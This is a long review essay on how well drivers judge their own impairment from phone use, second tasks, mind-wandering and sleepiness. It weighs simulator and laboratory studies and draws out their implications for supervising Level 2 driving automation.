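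The results of Roberts and colleagues are compatible with the near-zero correlations of 2008. All four of their tasks were parts of driving, and drivers can more easily judge how well they stopped than how much a phone worsened their stopping. Their measures also compared each driver's judgement with that driver's own performance, whereas the correlations show whether the drivers who thought the phone impaired them more were in fact more impaired.

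Students in Crisler's simulator seemed to judge their lane keeping better than any other part of their driving, although the 12 drivers on the track judged theirs badly. During the guessing game, changes in the time students spent fully inside the lane correlated at 0.73 with changes in their own ratings of lane keeping (95% confidence interval about 0.35 to 0.90, 15 students). During texting, actual and estimated time in the lane correlated at 0.84. The highest correlation between response times to pedestrians and students' own ratings in any task was 0.38, which was not significant.

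The results probably appear to conflict because they use different measures. On the track, the researchers measured how much the car swayed, while the 0.73 refers to time inside the lane, which changes only when a wheel touches the line, and a driver can see that happen. Chance may also have contributed, because Crisler's table for the guessing game has 36 correlations with measured driving and only two are significant, about as many as chance would produce. The strong result for texting makes chance a less likely explanation.

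Crisler draws a more worrying conclusion from the same pattern. Drivers on the phone may take steady steering as a sign that all their driving is fine, like Lee and colleagues' drivers who look away and find the car still in its lane. In the simulator, students held their lane slightly more steadily during the arithmetic and the guessing game than with no second task. They also responded to pedestrians about 0.08 seconds more slowly, but this delay gave them little feedback. If Crisler is right, visible feedback improves a driver's judgement of the task it comes from but can distort their judgement of the others. A Level 2 car takes over the steering, where people seem to judge their own performance fairly well, and leaves the driver to watch for hazards, where they seem to judge it badly.

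The students' ratings only partly fit Crisler's account. After texting, which visibly harmed their steering, they rated their safety 12 points lower on a 100-point scale than they had predicted. But they also rated their safety 9.5 points lower than predicted after repeating words, which had no significant effect on their driving.

### What counts as a low-risk distraction

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What is the difference between perceived and actual risk of distracted driving?*, tested 17 experienced drivers on a real highway in Xi'an, China, using two activities that drivers in earlier surveys had considered low risk. For conversation, a researcher in the back seat asked the driver to add and subtract two-digit numbers. For watching other vehicles, the driver looked in the mirror whenever it felt safe and estimated the distance and speed of a vehicle coming up behind.

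Compared with normal driving, the car's sideways drift was about 12% lower while drivers did sums and 65% higher while they did the mirror task. Looks at the mirror lasted 1.9 seconds on average, and one lasted 5.6 seconds. The car moved about 10 centimetres sideways during looks shorter than a second and about 37 centimetres during looks longer than 3.5 seconds. Li and colleagues concluded that drivers misjudge the risk of visual tasks.

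The experiment doesn't show that, because the 17 drivers never rated the risk. The "low risk" label reflects other people's opinions of activities that only resemble the two tasks, and glancing at a passing car takes less effort than estimating the speed of a following one. The statistical tests also treat more than 6,000 measurements from 17 people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Sideways drift is the measure that conversation harms least. Its drop during the sums doesn't show whether the drivers would have noticed a braking car, and on the test track a similar task nearly doubled the rate of stopping errors.

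### Too much or too little

Drivers generally know that a second task makes driving harder. Crisler's students rated their driving as worse with every second task than without one. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), 29 drivers in a simulator agreed more strongly that "it was complicated to drive safely" when they were cognitively distracted, and also when their surroundings were complex rather than simple. These are group averages, so they don't show whether the drivers whose performance suffered most were the ones who found driving safely most complicated.

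A laboratory experiment that did not involve driving more clearly separates knowing that a second task will hurt performance from knowing by how much. In *Metacognition of multitasking* (2014), people used a mouse to keep a cursor inside a small target that moved erratically. They also practised a listening task that required remembering what they had heard one, two or three items earlier. After learning how well they had done at the tracking alone, they predicted how well they would do with both tasks at once, and then did both. Most people correctly predicted that they would do worse, but a majority overestimated the loss. Predicted and actual losses were almost uncorrelated.

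In Finley and colleagues' first experiment, 69 people overestimated how much a listening task would hurt their tracking. In the last practice round of tracking alone, they kept the cursor on target 61% of the time on average. They predicted that this would fall to 34% during the hardest version of the listening task, but it fell only to 55%. Their tracking barely worsened as the listening task got harder, though they had expected it to worsen a lot. A second experiment with 48 people had almost the same result.

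The evidence that drivers generally underestimate distraction is weaker than its reputation suggests. The cursor trackers and the 12 drivers on the test track both overestimated how much a second task impaired their performance. EHS Today's *NSC: Drivers Are More Distracted Than They Realize* (2009), a trade-press article on the guessing-game experiment, reported that drivers tend to underestimate how much other activities distract them. But the experiment's main finding was that drivers ranked the two tasks in the wrong order, which is compatible with overestimating the effects of both. The low correlations for confidence among women in 2004 and the near-zero correlations in 2008 don't show whether drivers overestimate or underestimate distraction, because a correlation doesn't measure the average error.

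Overestimates occurred where the real loss was small. During the guessing game, most of Crisler's students stayed inside the lane slightly more than without it, yet all but one rated their lane keeping as worse. Both overestimates and underestimates could arise if people judge the effect from a general belief that distraction is harmful, rather than by observing their own performance. Such a belief exaggerates the harm when a distraction does little and may understate it when a distraction does a lot, and it would be the same for a driver who copes well as for one who doesn't. Crisler warns that the students may also have given the answers they thought the experimenter wanted.

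*Attention in our digital ecosystem*, a review of research on using several media at once, describes large variability in whether people understand how multitasking affects them. In some studies, they predict and recall the effect accurately. Drivers' ratings after a phone call may be less accurate, since phone use can itself make people less aware of their errors, as Sanbonmatsu, Strayer and colleagues found in *Cell-phone use diminishes self-awareness of impaired driving*.

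Crisler's second experiment tested whether drivers who exaggerate the effects of distraction compensate by slowing down. Another 15 students drove the same road with the speedometer covered, and Crisler asked them to choose a speed that kept them as safe during the guessing game as they had been without it. They did not adjust their speed to offset the distraction. They may have had less reason to slow down in a simulator than on a real road, because a crash could not hurt them. But Crisler had asked them directly to compensate, and they could have done so by easing off the accelerator.

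## Why distraction can also impair self-assessment

A driver on the phone has to judge their driving while the call takes up some of their attention. If judging also needs attention, the call causes the driver to make more errors and notice a smaller share of them.

### The shared-attention account

This idea goes back to Nelson and Narens's 1990 model, in which people think on two levels. On one level they do the task, such as steering or learning a word. On the other they monitor how the task is going and decide what to do about it. Peng and Tullis (2021) explain in *Dividing attention impairs metacognitive control more than monitoring* that models of this kind assume the two levels compete for the same limited attention.

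A driver who brakes late while chatting to a friend can judge their driving correctly only if they notice the delay, recognise it as a mistake and remember it when they assess themselves. The conversation can interfere with each step. If they are then asked how well they drove, they have few observations to draw on, so they answer from general beliefs, such as "phones are dangerous" or "I'm good at doing two things at once".

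Those beliefs are a poor substitute. *Attention in our digital ecosystem* describes them as typically stable and built up gradually with experience, so a driver can't use them to recognize that the last ten seconds went badly. They may also be wrong on average. In *Who Multi-Tasks and Why?* (2013), people were overconfident about their multitasking, and their perceived ability had little relation to their actual ability.

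The rival view is that monitoring takes almost no attention. People can judge how well they are doing by how easy the task feels, which they notice without trying. For example, a word pair that makes sense at once seems easy to remember. A distracted person would then keep most of their insight into their own performance, as long as ease was a good guide to it.

Under both views, distracted people can know that they are doing worse than usual, because they can infer it from a general belief that distraction hurts performance. The views differ on relative accuracy, which is how well people can tell their good moments from their bad ones. If monitoring competes for attention, distraction should reduce relative accuracy.

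### A phone call in a simulator

Sanbonmatsu and colleagues had 100 students drive about eight kilometres of simulated city streets, which took roughly 20 minutes. Half talked to a friend or relative on a hands-free phone. The route had 12 hazards, including an ambulance and pedestrians at a crossing partly hidden by other vehicles. An experimenter behind the car counted errors on a checklist, which classed speeding and failing to signal as minor and the other ten types as serious. Afterwards the students filled in the same checklist from memory and rated how safely they had driven.

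The phone group made more serious errors and rated their driving as less safe, so as a group they seemed to know that the call had done some harm. Their individual ratings were much less informative. These are the correlations, with approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Correlation between | No phone | Hands-free phone |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated safety and serious errors | −0.37 (−0.59 to −0.10) | 0.25 (−0.03 to 0.49) |
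| Remembered and actual serious errors | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.61) | 0.05 (−0.23 to 0.32) |
| Confidence in driving while distracted and serious errors | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.05) | 0.13 (−0.15 to 0.39) |

Students without a phone who made more serious errors tended to rate themselves as less safe and to remember more errors. Students with a phone showed neither tendency. The 0.25 would mean that phone users who made more serious errors felt safer, but its interval includes zero, so it is safer to say that the phone group's ratings were uninformative. The difference between the groups was significant for the safety ratings but not for remembered errors (p = 0.077).

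The phone group remembered 5.86 serious errors on average and actually made 5.80. A group can get its average right even if its members are guessing, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues put the match down to luck, and the results from the group without a phone make that more believable. Those students had more insight into their errors, but their average was less accurate. They remembered about as many serious errors as the phone group although they made fewer, so they probably overcounted.

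The experiment doesn't show when the phone group lost its insight, because the students gave their ratings after the drive. A driver might notice a mistake, correct it, and forget it by the end because they were listening to a friend. That driver would have been paying enough attention to their own driving at the time.

Students without a phone also had modest insight, since a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in errors. The result for confidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because these students never drove distracted in the experiment. Their confidence in driving while distracted was correlated with the errors they made while undistracted, which may not be a good guide to how they would cope with a call.

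### Forecasts made with full attention

People can also misjudge how much a second task will hurt their performance when nothing is distracting them. In *Metacognition of multitasking*, people who tracked a cursor forecast their losses before they combined the two tasks. They expected too large a loss, and a person's forecast was no guide to how much that person's performance actually fell.

People seem to have based their forecasts on a general rule that harder tasks interfere more. In Finley and colleagues' first experiment, the average forecast fell from 50% to 42% to 34% as the listening task got harder, while actual tracking stayed between 55% and 58%. Forecasts also varied nearly twice as much from person to person as actual performance did.

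Competition for attention can't explain these errors, because people had no other task when they made their forecasts. But the errors show that a general belief is of little use when distraction leaves a driver with nothing else to judge by.

### Two tasks, then three

Distraction usually worsens both performance and judgement, so it is hard to tell whether judgement suffers in its own right. Someone who is mostly guessing has trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones, so self-assessment gets worse automatically as a task gets harder. *Resilience of perceptual metacognition in a dual-task paradigm* (Konishi, Compain and colleagues, 2020) allows for this with a measure called the M-ratio, which compares how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones with how well it should, given how good they are at the task. An M-ratio of 1 means that their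 confidence makes full use of the information behind their answers, and a lower value means that some of that information is lost.

In one study, 87 people watched a cloud of dots for 1.5 or 0.3 seconds. They judged whether there were more red dots or blue ones, whether the white dots were drifting up or down, or both. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 50 (a guess) to 100 (certain). Doing both tasks slowed people down and made them worse at judging colour. The M-ratio did not fall significantly in either task. For colour it rose from about 0.69 to 0.86, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the rise.

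This result is hard to explain with the shared-attention account, because people had two performances to monitor and their judgement did not get worse. Konishi and colleagues cite earlier experiments with different results. Maniscalco and Lau (2015) found that an easy memory task did not make people's confidence in their visual judgements less accurate, but a much harder one did. Corallo and colleagues (2008) found that people who estimated their own response times did not notice how much a second task had slowed them. Similarly, the drivers on the test track could not tell how much later they braked when they were on the phone.

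Konishi's group then tested a heavier load in *Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm* (2021). Seventeen people followed a moving dot with a mouse, classified cartoon space invaders as angry or friendly, and listened to a stream of digits, pressing a key when a digit matched the one two places earlier. They did these tasks separately or all at once, in trials of 12 to 21 seconds, and estimated their score after each trial. Because each person gave hundreds of ratings, the researchers could check whether people did better on the trials they rated higher.

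When people did three tasks at once, their ratings became less accurate for all three. Fourteen of the 17 participants got worse at judging their tracking, and 12 got worse at judging each of the other two tasks. The tracking result matters most because people's insight declined even though they tracked about as well during three tasks (on target 45% of the time) as during one (43%). The researchers also looked for three other causes and rejected them: confidence in one task affecting the ratings of another, interference between targets that came close together, and people judging a whole trial by its last few seconds.

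Twelve out of 17 is weak evidence on its own, because at least that many people would get worse by chance about one time in 14 if the extra tasks made no difference. The evidence across all the tasks and trials is much stronger. Fifteen of the 17 underrated themselves during the triple task, so it made their self-assessments less accurate without making them overconfident.

### Learning words while interrupted

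Two groups of researchers asked the same question about memory. Peng and Tullis had people study word pairs and predict, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to remember each one. Half of the participants also classified tones as low, middle or high. Guo, Liu and colleagues used a similar method with 115 people in *Can you accurately monitor your behaviors while multitasking?* In a second experiment with 77 students, they replaced the tones with message alerts from the Chinese apps WeChat and QQ.

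In the table, relative accuracy is the correlation between each person's predictions and what they later remembered, averaged across people. The overestimate is in percentage points.

| Experiment | Relative accuracy, full attention | Relative accuracy, second task | Overestimate, full attention | Overestimate, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and Tullis, 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 11 | 18 |
| Peng and Tullis, 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 14 | 29 |
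| Peng and Tullis, 3 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 8 | 19 |
| Guo and colleagues, one tone per pair | 0.69 | 0.36 | 18 | 30 |
| Guo and colleagues, two tones per pair | 0.69 | 0.28 | 18 | 30 |
| Guo and colleagues, message alerts | 0.59 | 0.47 | 19 | 30 |

People overestimated their memory more when distracted in every comparison, though the difference was not significant in Peng and Tullis's first experiment. Relative accuracy did not change significantly in any of Peng and Tullis's experiments, but it roughly halved in Guo's first experiment.

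Scores on the tone tasks don't support Guo and colleagues' suggestion that Peng and Tullis's tones were too easy to use up people's attention. Peng and Tullis's participants classified between 59% and 76% of the tones correctly, while Guo's group with one tone per pair got 90% right and still lost about half of its relative accuracy. Guo's tones also stopped before people made each prediction, so the tones weren't competing for attention during the judgment. Peng and Tullis's participants were still handling tones when they made their predictions, at least in the later experiments, yet their relative accuracy held up better. If shared attention were the explanation, their relative accuracy should have fallen more.

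Poor memory may account for part of the drop in Guo's experiment. The group with two tones remembered only about six of the 36 pairs, so each person's correlation depended on a few successes. Unlike the M-ratio, the correlation isn't adjusted for how well people did.

### Where the account fits

Konishi's group suggests that self-assessment suffers only when the tasks together demand more attention than a person has. Judging the dots may have left people too little attention for answering but enough for rating their answers. This is plausible, but these experiments had no separate measure of overload, so researchers infer it from the loss of insight it is supposed to explain.

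In another negative result, *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement* found that occupying people's working memory did not make their confidence less efficient. Their efficiency was fairly low to begin with, though, so it may have had little room to fall.

Another possibility is that people can judge themselves accurately while distracted but don't make the effort. *Metacognition is mentally demanding* proposes that people use shortcuts to avoid the work of monitoring. If so, paying them to judge carefully should help. Two of the four dot experiments paid a bonus that depended partly on how accurate people's confidence was, and the other two paid a flat fee. Konishi and colleagues found no sign of a dual-task loss in any of them, so the bonus can't be what protected people's judgement.

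The kind of second task may matter as much as its difficulty. In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, the M-ratio did not change significantly when people also had to judge gender from sentences presented forwards or backwards. It did differ across the full set of conditions, which included a second task that required working out what someone else thinks or feels, while performance on the main task did not. If people use some of the same abilities to understand other minds and their own, chatting with a friend could impair a driver's self-assessment more than equally hard arithmetic would, though applying this to driving is a guess.

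The results depended more on what people had to judge than on how difficult the second task was, though the pattern isn't perfect. In the dot experiments, distraction did not impair people's judgments of confidence in a single answer they had just given. Their ratings of a longer stretch of performance got worse, both over 15 seconds of the triple task and over a 20-minute drive with a phone. A stretch of driving has no single moment of decision that leaves drivers feeling sure or unsure, so they have to keep watching themselves and remember what they saw. Guo's results are the exception, because self-assessment got worse there even though people rated one word pair at a time. Someone supervising a car has to judge their performance over longer stretches, and may not notice their mind wandering during them.

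### Knowing without acting

Peng and Tullis found a clearer impairment in how people used their judgements. In the second and third experiments, people chose half of the word pairs to study again. The researchers followed those choices for half of the pairs and did the reverse for the rest. With full attention, people remembered more of the pairs for which their choices were followed. Distracted people gained no significant benefit from having their choices followed, even though they were almost as good at predicting which pairs they would forget.

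The distracted group's choices followed their predictions less closely. People mostly chose to restudy the pairs they expected to forget, so the correlation between prediction and choice was negative. In the second experiment it was −0.64 with full attention and −0.45 with the tones, and in the third it was −0.69 and −0.48. There is weaker evidence that the distracted group also benefited less from their choices, since that difference was significant in the second experiment but not in the third.

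A distracted driver could fail in the same way, by sensing that they have looked away for too long but carrying on anyway. Crisler's students may be an example, since they did not slow down to offset the guessing game even when asked to.

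## Mind-wandering and sleepiness that people do not notice

Watching a car steer itself down an empty motorway encourages both daydreaming and sleepiness, and a driver may not notice either. *Relationship between workload and mind-wandering in simulated driving* draws on the load theory of attention, which predicts that spare mental capacity leads to mind-wandering. A driver supervising Level 2 automation has plenty of spare capacity. People also tend to miss more the longer they monitor something.

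### Catching a wandering mind

Psychologists have two standard ways to study mind-wandering. In self-caught reporting, people press a key whenever they notice that their mind has left the task. In probe-caught reporting, researchers interrupt them with thought probes to ask whether it has. Researchers learn most by using both at once, because if someone who has agreed to press the key reports a lapse only when probed, they presumably had not noticed it.

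In 2004, Schooler, Reichle and Halpern used the two methods together on people who were reading. Readers noticed their minds wandering about four times in 45 minutes, yet they were also thinking about something else at about 15% of the probes. Schooler, Smallwood and colleagues describe the results in *Meta-awareness, perceptual decoupling and the wandering mind*.

In *Lost in the Sauce*, Sayette, Reichle and Schooler (2009) used the same method to test whether alcohol makes lapses harder to notice. They gave 54 men either vodka with cranberry juice or a placebo in a glass smeared with vodka, then had them read *War and Peace* on a screen for up to 30 minutes. A prompt asked "Were you zoning out?" every two to four minutes. Among the 50 men in the analysis, the drinkers reported mind-wandering at 25% of the prompts and the placebo group at 12%. The drinkers caught themselves no more often,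 an average of 1.24 times against 1.48 for the placebo group.

Sayette and colleagues concluded that alcohol both increases mind-wandering and makes people less likely to notice it. Probes caught the drinkers mind-wandering about twice as often as the placebo group, who caught themselves 1.48 times on average. At the same rate of noticing, the drinkers would have caught themselves an expected 3.09 times, significantly more than the 1.24 times they actually did. But the standard errors allow a ratio between the groups' probe-caught lapses as low as about 1.1, which would predict only 1.6 self-catches. The probes also can't show whether the drinkers' minds wandered more often or only for longer because they didn't notice.

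In *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading* (Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler, 2010), four students read the whole of *Sense and Sensibility* over 12 to 15 one-hour sessions. They caught their own minds wandering 22.5 times on average. They were also asked at intervals whether their minds were wandering, and 9.3% of these probes revealed a lapse they had not reported.

If researchers probe people at random times, the share of probes that find them in a lapse roughly equals the share of time they spend in lapses they haven't noticed. Dividing the total time in these lapses by the number of times people catch themselves gives a crude estimate of how long a lapse lasts before they notice it.

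| Readers | Probes that caught a lapse | Self-catches | Reading time | Unnoticed minutes per self-catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 experiment | 15% | 4 | 45 min | 1.7 |
| Sayette and colleagues, placebo | 12% | 1.48 | 24 min | 1.9 |
| Sayette and colleagues, alcohol | 25% | 1.24 | 22 min | 4.5 |
| Reichle and colleagues | 9.3% | 22.5 | 13.5 h | 3.3 |

The last column probably overstates how long a typical lapse lasts, because lapses that end unnoticed add to the total lapse time but not to the number of self-catches. Even so, a car at 110 km/h covers more than three kilometres in 1.7 minutes.

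People may notice an empty mind more easily than a wandering one. In *Mind-blanking*, people reported on their own about four spells of thinking about nothing for each one that a probe caught, compared with 1.5 to 2 for mind-wandering in the reading experiments. The difference could also be because blank spells are shorter and so seldom coincide with a probe.

### Whether to believe the reports

The argument from the two methods assumes that people press the key whenever they notice their mind wandering. A reader might notice a pleasant daydream, decide to continue it, and admit it only when asked. Researchers therefore distinguish tuning out, which is mind-wandering that the person is aware of, from zoning out, which is mind-wandering that the person is not aware of. *A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* gives the example of someone lost in thought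 at a traffic light until a car horn alerts them that it has turned green.

One solution is to ask people which kind of lapse they had. In *Going AWOL in the Brain*, each probe offered three answers: on task, tuned out (aware of the lapse) or zoned out (unaware of it). Schooler and colleagues report that zoning out goes with more failures to hold back a response, and with a poorer grasp of the text, than tuning out does, so the answers carry some information. But the probe itself makes people aware of the lapse, so they have to remember whether they knew about it a second earlier. Researchers have no independent record to check that memory against.

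*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* reviews several experiments showing that the way researchers ask also changes how much mind-wandering they find. Asking people whether they had been mind-wandering gave a rate of 34%, higher than asking whether they had been on task. Rates were also higher when probes had two possible answers than when they had three, and higher with three than with five. With only two answers, people who were worrying about their performance or listening to a noise outside have to report either mind-wandering or being on task.

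Seli, Carriere and colleagues (2013), in *How few and far between?*, found that people reported more mind-wandering when the probes were further apart. Each probe may pull people back to the task, so frequent probes may reduce the mind-wandering they are meant to measure. Rates of mind-wandering are therefore hard to compare between experiments that space their probes differently.

People might also be reluctant to admit to lapses. If they deny lapses when probed, the true rate is higher than the reported one. If they answer the probes honestly but avoid pressing the key to report one, researchers will mistake embarrassment for lack of awareness. Describing mind-wandering to people in a positive or negative light made no measurable difference to what they reported, which is mild evidence against embarrassment.

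Varao-Sousa and Kingstone (2018), in *Are mind wandering rates an artifact of the probe-caught method?*, added six probes to the second of three psychology lectures to test whether probes distort people's behaviour. The 86 students caught themselves mind-wandering an average of 6.7, 6.3 and 6.0 times in the three lectures, so the probes made no detectable difference. Students were mind-wandering at 40% of the probes, and those who caught themselves more often in that lecture were also more likely to be mind-wandering when probed (a correlation of 0.50). Someone who often notices their mind wandering may therefore just have more lapses to notice, and is not necessarily good at monitoring it.

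Eye movements are useful evidence because they don't depend on what people say. Before lapses, readers in a study by Reichle and colleagues looked at words for longer than in normal reading, and the length and familiarity of a word affected their gaze less. The researchers inferred that the mind wanders for up to two minutes before anyone catches it. This inference is less certain, because their two-minute window includes the final 30 seconds, so a short lapse at the end could have raised the average.

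### Why a daydream is hard to notice

People can report a daydream when asked, so the difficulty is in thinking to ask themselves. Schooler and colleagues suggest that mind-wandering occupies the brain regions people need for noticing it. They cite a brain-scanning experiment by Christoff and colleagues, in which regions involved in detecting errors and monitoring one's own thoughts were more active during lapses people said they had been unaware of. This explanation resembles the shared-attention account of phone calls, with the daydream as the distraction. But it is inferred from an overlap in brain regions, and a region that is active during a daydream might still be able to perform its usual function.

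It is also unclear whether noticing a lapse ends it. Schooler and colleagues suggest that something else may interrupt the train of thought, and that people realise only afterwards that their mind had wandered but believe they caught it themselves. In the last 2.5 seconds before they pressed the key to report a lapse, Reichle's readers looked at fewer words and looked off the text more often. They may have been starting to notice the lapse, or it may already have been ending. If outside events end most lapses, a supervisor on a quiet road will have longer ones, because little happens there to interrupt them.

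### Mind-wandering at the wheel

In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues (2017) had nine people aged 18 to 29 drive the same simulated highway twice a day for five days. Each 20-minute drive was on a mostly straight road with no other traffic. When a tone sounded, the drivers touched a screen to say whether they had been on task or mind-wandering. If they had been mind-wandering, a second screen asked whether they had been aware of it. The next tone sounded 30 to 90 seconds after they answered.

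The drivers reported mind-wandering at 70% of the probes and said they had been aware of it in 65% of those cases. Their minds had therefore wandered without their noticing at about a quarter of all probes. At nearly half, they knew their minds had wandered but had not returned to the task, though they had little reason to during a dull drive in a simulator.

The drivers' awareness of their mind-wandering increased over the five days, although the amount of mind-wandering did not change significantly. They may have learned to check on themselves over ten drives with a probe every minute or so. They may also have become quicker to press "aware".

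When drivers were mind-wandering, the car kept closer to the centre of the lane and swayed less in the ten seconds before a probe than when they were on task. They also made fewer steering corrections. The car's movements therefore gave them no warning that their attention had lapsed, and, as in Crisler's simulator, steady steering could mislead drivers into thinking they are attentive.

Electrodes on the scalp did pick up stronger alpha waves before probes that the drivers answered with "mind wandering". This brain rhythm tends to strengthen when people turn their attention inwards. On these occasions the tone also produced a weaker P3a, a brain response that researchers link to turning attention towards something new. An earlier response to the tone did not differ, so the drivers may have heard it equally well but paid less attention to it. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that drivers may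 also be less likely to detect a warning while their minds are wandering.

The experiment shows little about safety, because the road had no hazards. Baldwin's group also compared all mind-wandering with being on task, so the recordings don't confirm that the lapses drivers reported as unaware differed from the rest. The sample of nine young adults was small, regardless of how many probes each person answered.

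Baldwin and colleagues cite two other driving experiments, one in which mind-wandering drivers went faster than attentive ones and one in which they went slower. The amount of mind-wandering also depends on the road and the driver. In *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Attentional States and Driving Styles in Simulated Driving*, mind-wandering rates on a one-hour urban and suburban route were 49% for risky drivers and 36% for safe ones, compared with 70% on the empty highway in Baldwin's study.

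Researchers would like to detect lapses without interrupting the driver. *Automatic detection of mind wandering in a simulated driving task* describes a study in which 40 drivers in Kyoto followed a car at 20 metres and reported their mind-wandering, so that researchers could look for signs of it in their driving. Any detector developed this way relies on drivers' own reports being correct. It can find lapses that drivers admit to when asked, but if they wrongly say they were attentive, it learns to treat those lapses as attention.

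### How sleepy drivers rate themselves

Sleepiness is easier to check than mind-wandering because it has visible signs. The most common self-rating is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep"). According to *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, the scale's developers put overpowering sleepiness at the top because everyone would recognise it. They tested a prototype on people who stared at a spot on a screen while electrodes recorded their brain activity, and counted a lapse each time a participant's eyes left the spot.

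Researchers often compare these ratings with PERCLOS, the percentage of time a person's eyelids are more than 80% closed. Gaspar and Carney (2023), in *Drowsiness and Decision Making During Long Drives*, used a stricter version that counted only fully closed eyes. They had 90 people drive 150 miles on a simulated motorway, starting at 11 pm or 2.30 am after a day without naps. The drivers rated their sleepiness at four points, and coders used video to measure how long their eyes had been closed during a minute just before each rating.

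Gaspar and Carney grouped both measures into three levels. On the eyelid measure, "low" meant the eyes were closed for at most 12.5% of the minute, and "high" meant more than 25% (15 seconds).

| Self-rating | Eyelids: low | Eyelids: moderate | Eyelids: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 32 | 80 | 16 | 128 |
| Moderate (5–7) | 17 | 65 | 18 | 100 |
| High (8–9) | 7 | 64 | 30 | 101 |

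When drivers rated their drowsiness as low, their eyelids indicated moderate or high drowsiness 75% of the time. The figure for all ratings was 83%, so low ratings did go with somewhat more open eyes. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which funded the study, points out that drivers rated their drowsiness as low in a quarter of the cases where their eyelids indicated high drowsiness.

Drivers' sleepiness ratings matched their eyelid levels on 127 of the 329 occasions (39%), compared with 32% expected by chance. Drivers rated themselves as less sleepy than their eyelids indicated 114 times and as sleepier 88 times. These two counts depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose, since a rating of 5 is not inherently equivalent to having one's eyes closed for 12.5% of a minute.

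Drivers had a limited ability to tell their sleepier moments from their more alert ones, and this finding does not depend on matching the scales in this way. Their eyelids indicated high drowsiness for 30% of their high sleepiness ratings and 13% of their low ones.

The counts should be treated with caution. Gaspar and Carney list a median eyelid closure of about 30% of the minute for ratings of 8 and 9, so at least half of those moments should count as high on the eyelid measure. In the table, only 30 of 101 do. The two sets of figures may come from different minutes of video.

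Eyelid closure may not be the best standard for judging self-ratings of sleepiness. Drivers who rated themselves sleepier also swerved more within the lane (p = 0.04), whereas eyelid closure had no significant relationship with swerving (p = 0.25). A difference that small doesn't prove that self-ratings are the better guide to driving, but it makes it harder to call them inaccurate just because they disagree with eyelid closure.

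Self-ratings track sleepiness better when the differences are large. In *On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age*, drivers rated themselves much sleepier after sleep deprivation than when well rested, and sleepier as the drive went on. Ratings rose in both younger and older drivers, but eyelid closure rose significantly only in the younger ones. The drivers presumably knew they had missed a night's sleep, so they could have given higher ratings without feeling much sleepier.

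Evidence is mixed on how well drivers judge smaller changes in their sleepiness during a drive. *Detecting Driver Drowsiness Based on Sensors* cites one experiment in which drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness, taken every five minutes, were related to how long their blinks lasted, and another in which ratings taken every two minutes did not agree with how much the car moved about in its lane.

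### Feeling sleepy and driving on

Gaspar and Carney's drivers could stop at a rest area about every 20 miles. To imitate the wish to get home, the researchers promised $50 plus a dollar for every minute under three hours, and said that anyone who crashed or left the road would lose all of it. A typical break lasted eight or nine minutes, so it cost the driver about $8 or $9.

Only the drivers' own sleepiness ratings predicted whether they stopped. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds of a break by 84%, while eyelid closure, swerving and time at the wheel made no significant difference. Drivers mentioned how they were driving as a reason for only two of the 57 breaks. Errors in the ratings matter because a sleepy driver who feels fine has no other prompt to stop.

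But accurate ratings would not have been enough to make drivers stop. Drivers who gave themselves a 9, meaning they were fighting sleep, stopped on only 7 of 30 occasions. Like the distracted learners in Peng and Tullis's experiments, they did not act on what they knew. About half of the 90 drivers never took a break. However, they were in a simulator, where they could lose only money by falling asleep.

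People can also know that they are sleepy without knowing how soon they will fall asleep. Gaspar and Carney cite earlier work by Reyner and Horne in which drowsy drivers generally knew they were drowsy, but some underestimated how likely they were to nod off. In interviews with drivers who had crashed after falling asleep, 60% said they had felt at most moderately drowsy beforehand. These drivers were recalling the minutes before they fell asleep, and some had a reason to play down what they had felt.

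Automation seems to make drivers sleepier. According to *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, drivers' eyes are closed more of the time with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping on than when they drive by hand, and the difference is larger when the drivers are short of sleep.

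## Self-rated and measured attention while driving automation is on

In a 2025 simulator experiment, drivers with automation on rated their situation awareness higher than manual drivers did, yet travelled further before reacting to hazards, according to *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025). George Nasser, Ben Morrison and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia, who published the experiment in *Applied Ergonomics*, had people cover about six kilometres in automated and manual modes. Drivers using automation travelled further before reacting both to hazards that came with a warning, such as another car with its indicators on, and to surprise hazards, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign.

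So drivers felt most aware in the mode where they reacted latest. The university's account doesn't give the number of drivers or the size of the differences, so the extra distance could be a metre or two or several car lengths. The account describes the drivers as overestimating their awareness, but it's impossible to tell by how much, because ratings and metres are different scales. The averages also can't show whether the drivers who rated themselves highest reacted latest.

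Reaction distance also depends on more than attention. A driver with the automation on may notice the flashing indicators at once but wait to see whether the car slows down by itself. Speed also affects the distance. A manual driver might slow to 50 km/h near a parked van while the automation holds 60 km/h. If both drivers are equally attentive and take 1.5 seconds to react, the manual driver travels 21 metres in that time and the other travels 25.

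Measuring when drivers see a hazard separately from when they respond to it can reveal effects that response times alone would miss. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people complete four simulated city drives, by day and after dark, with manual control and with hands-off automation. Drivers detected hazards earlier in daylight, but their response times did not differ significantly between day and night.

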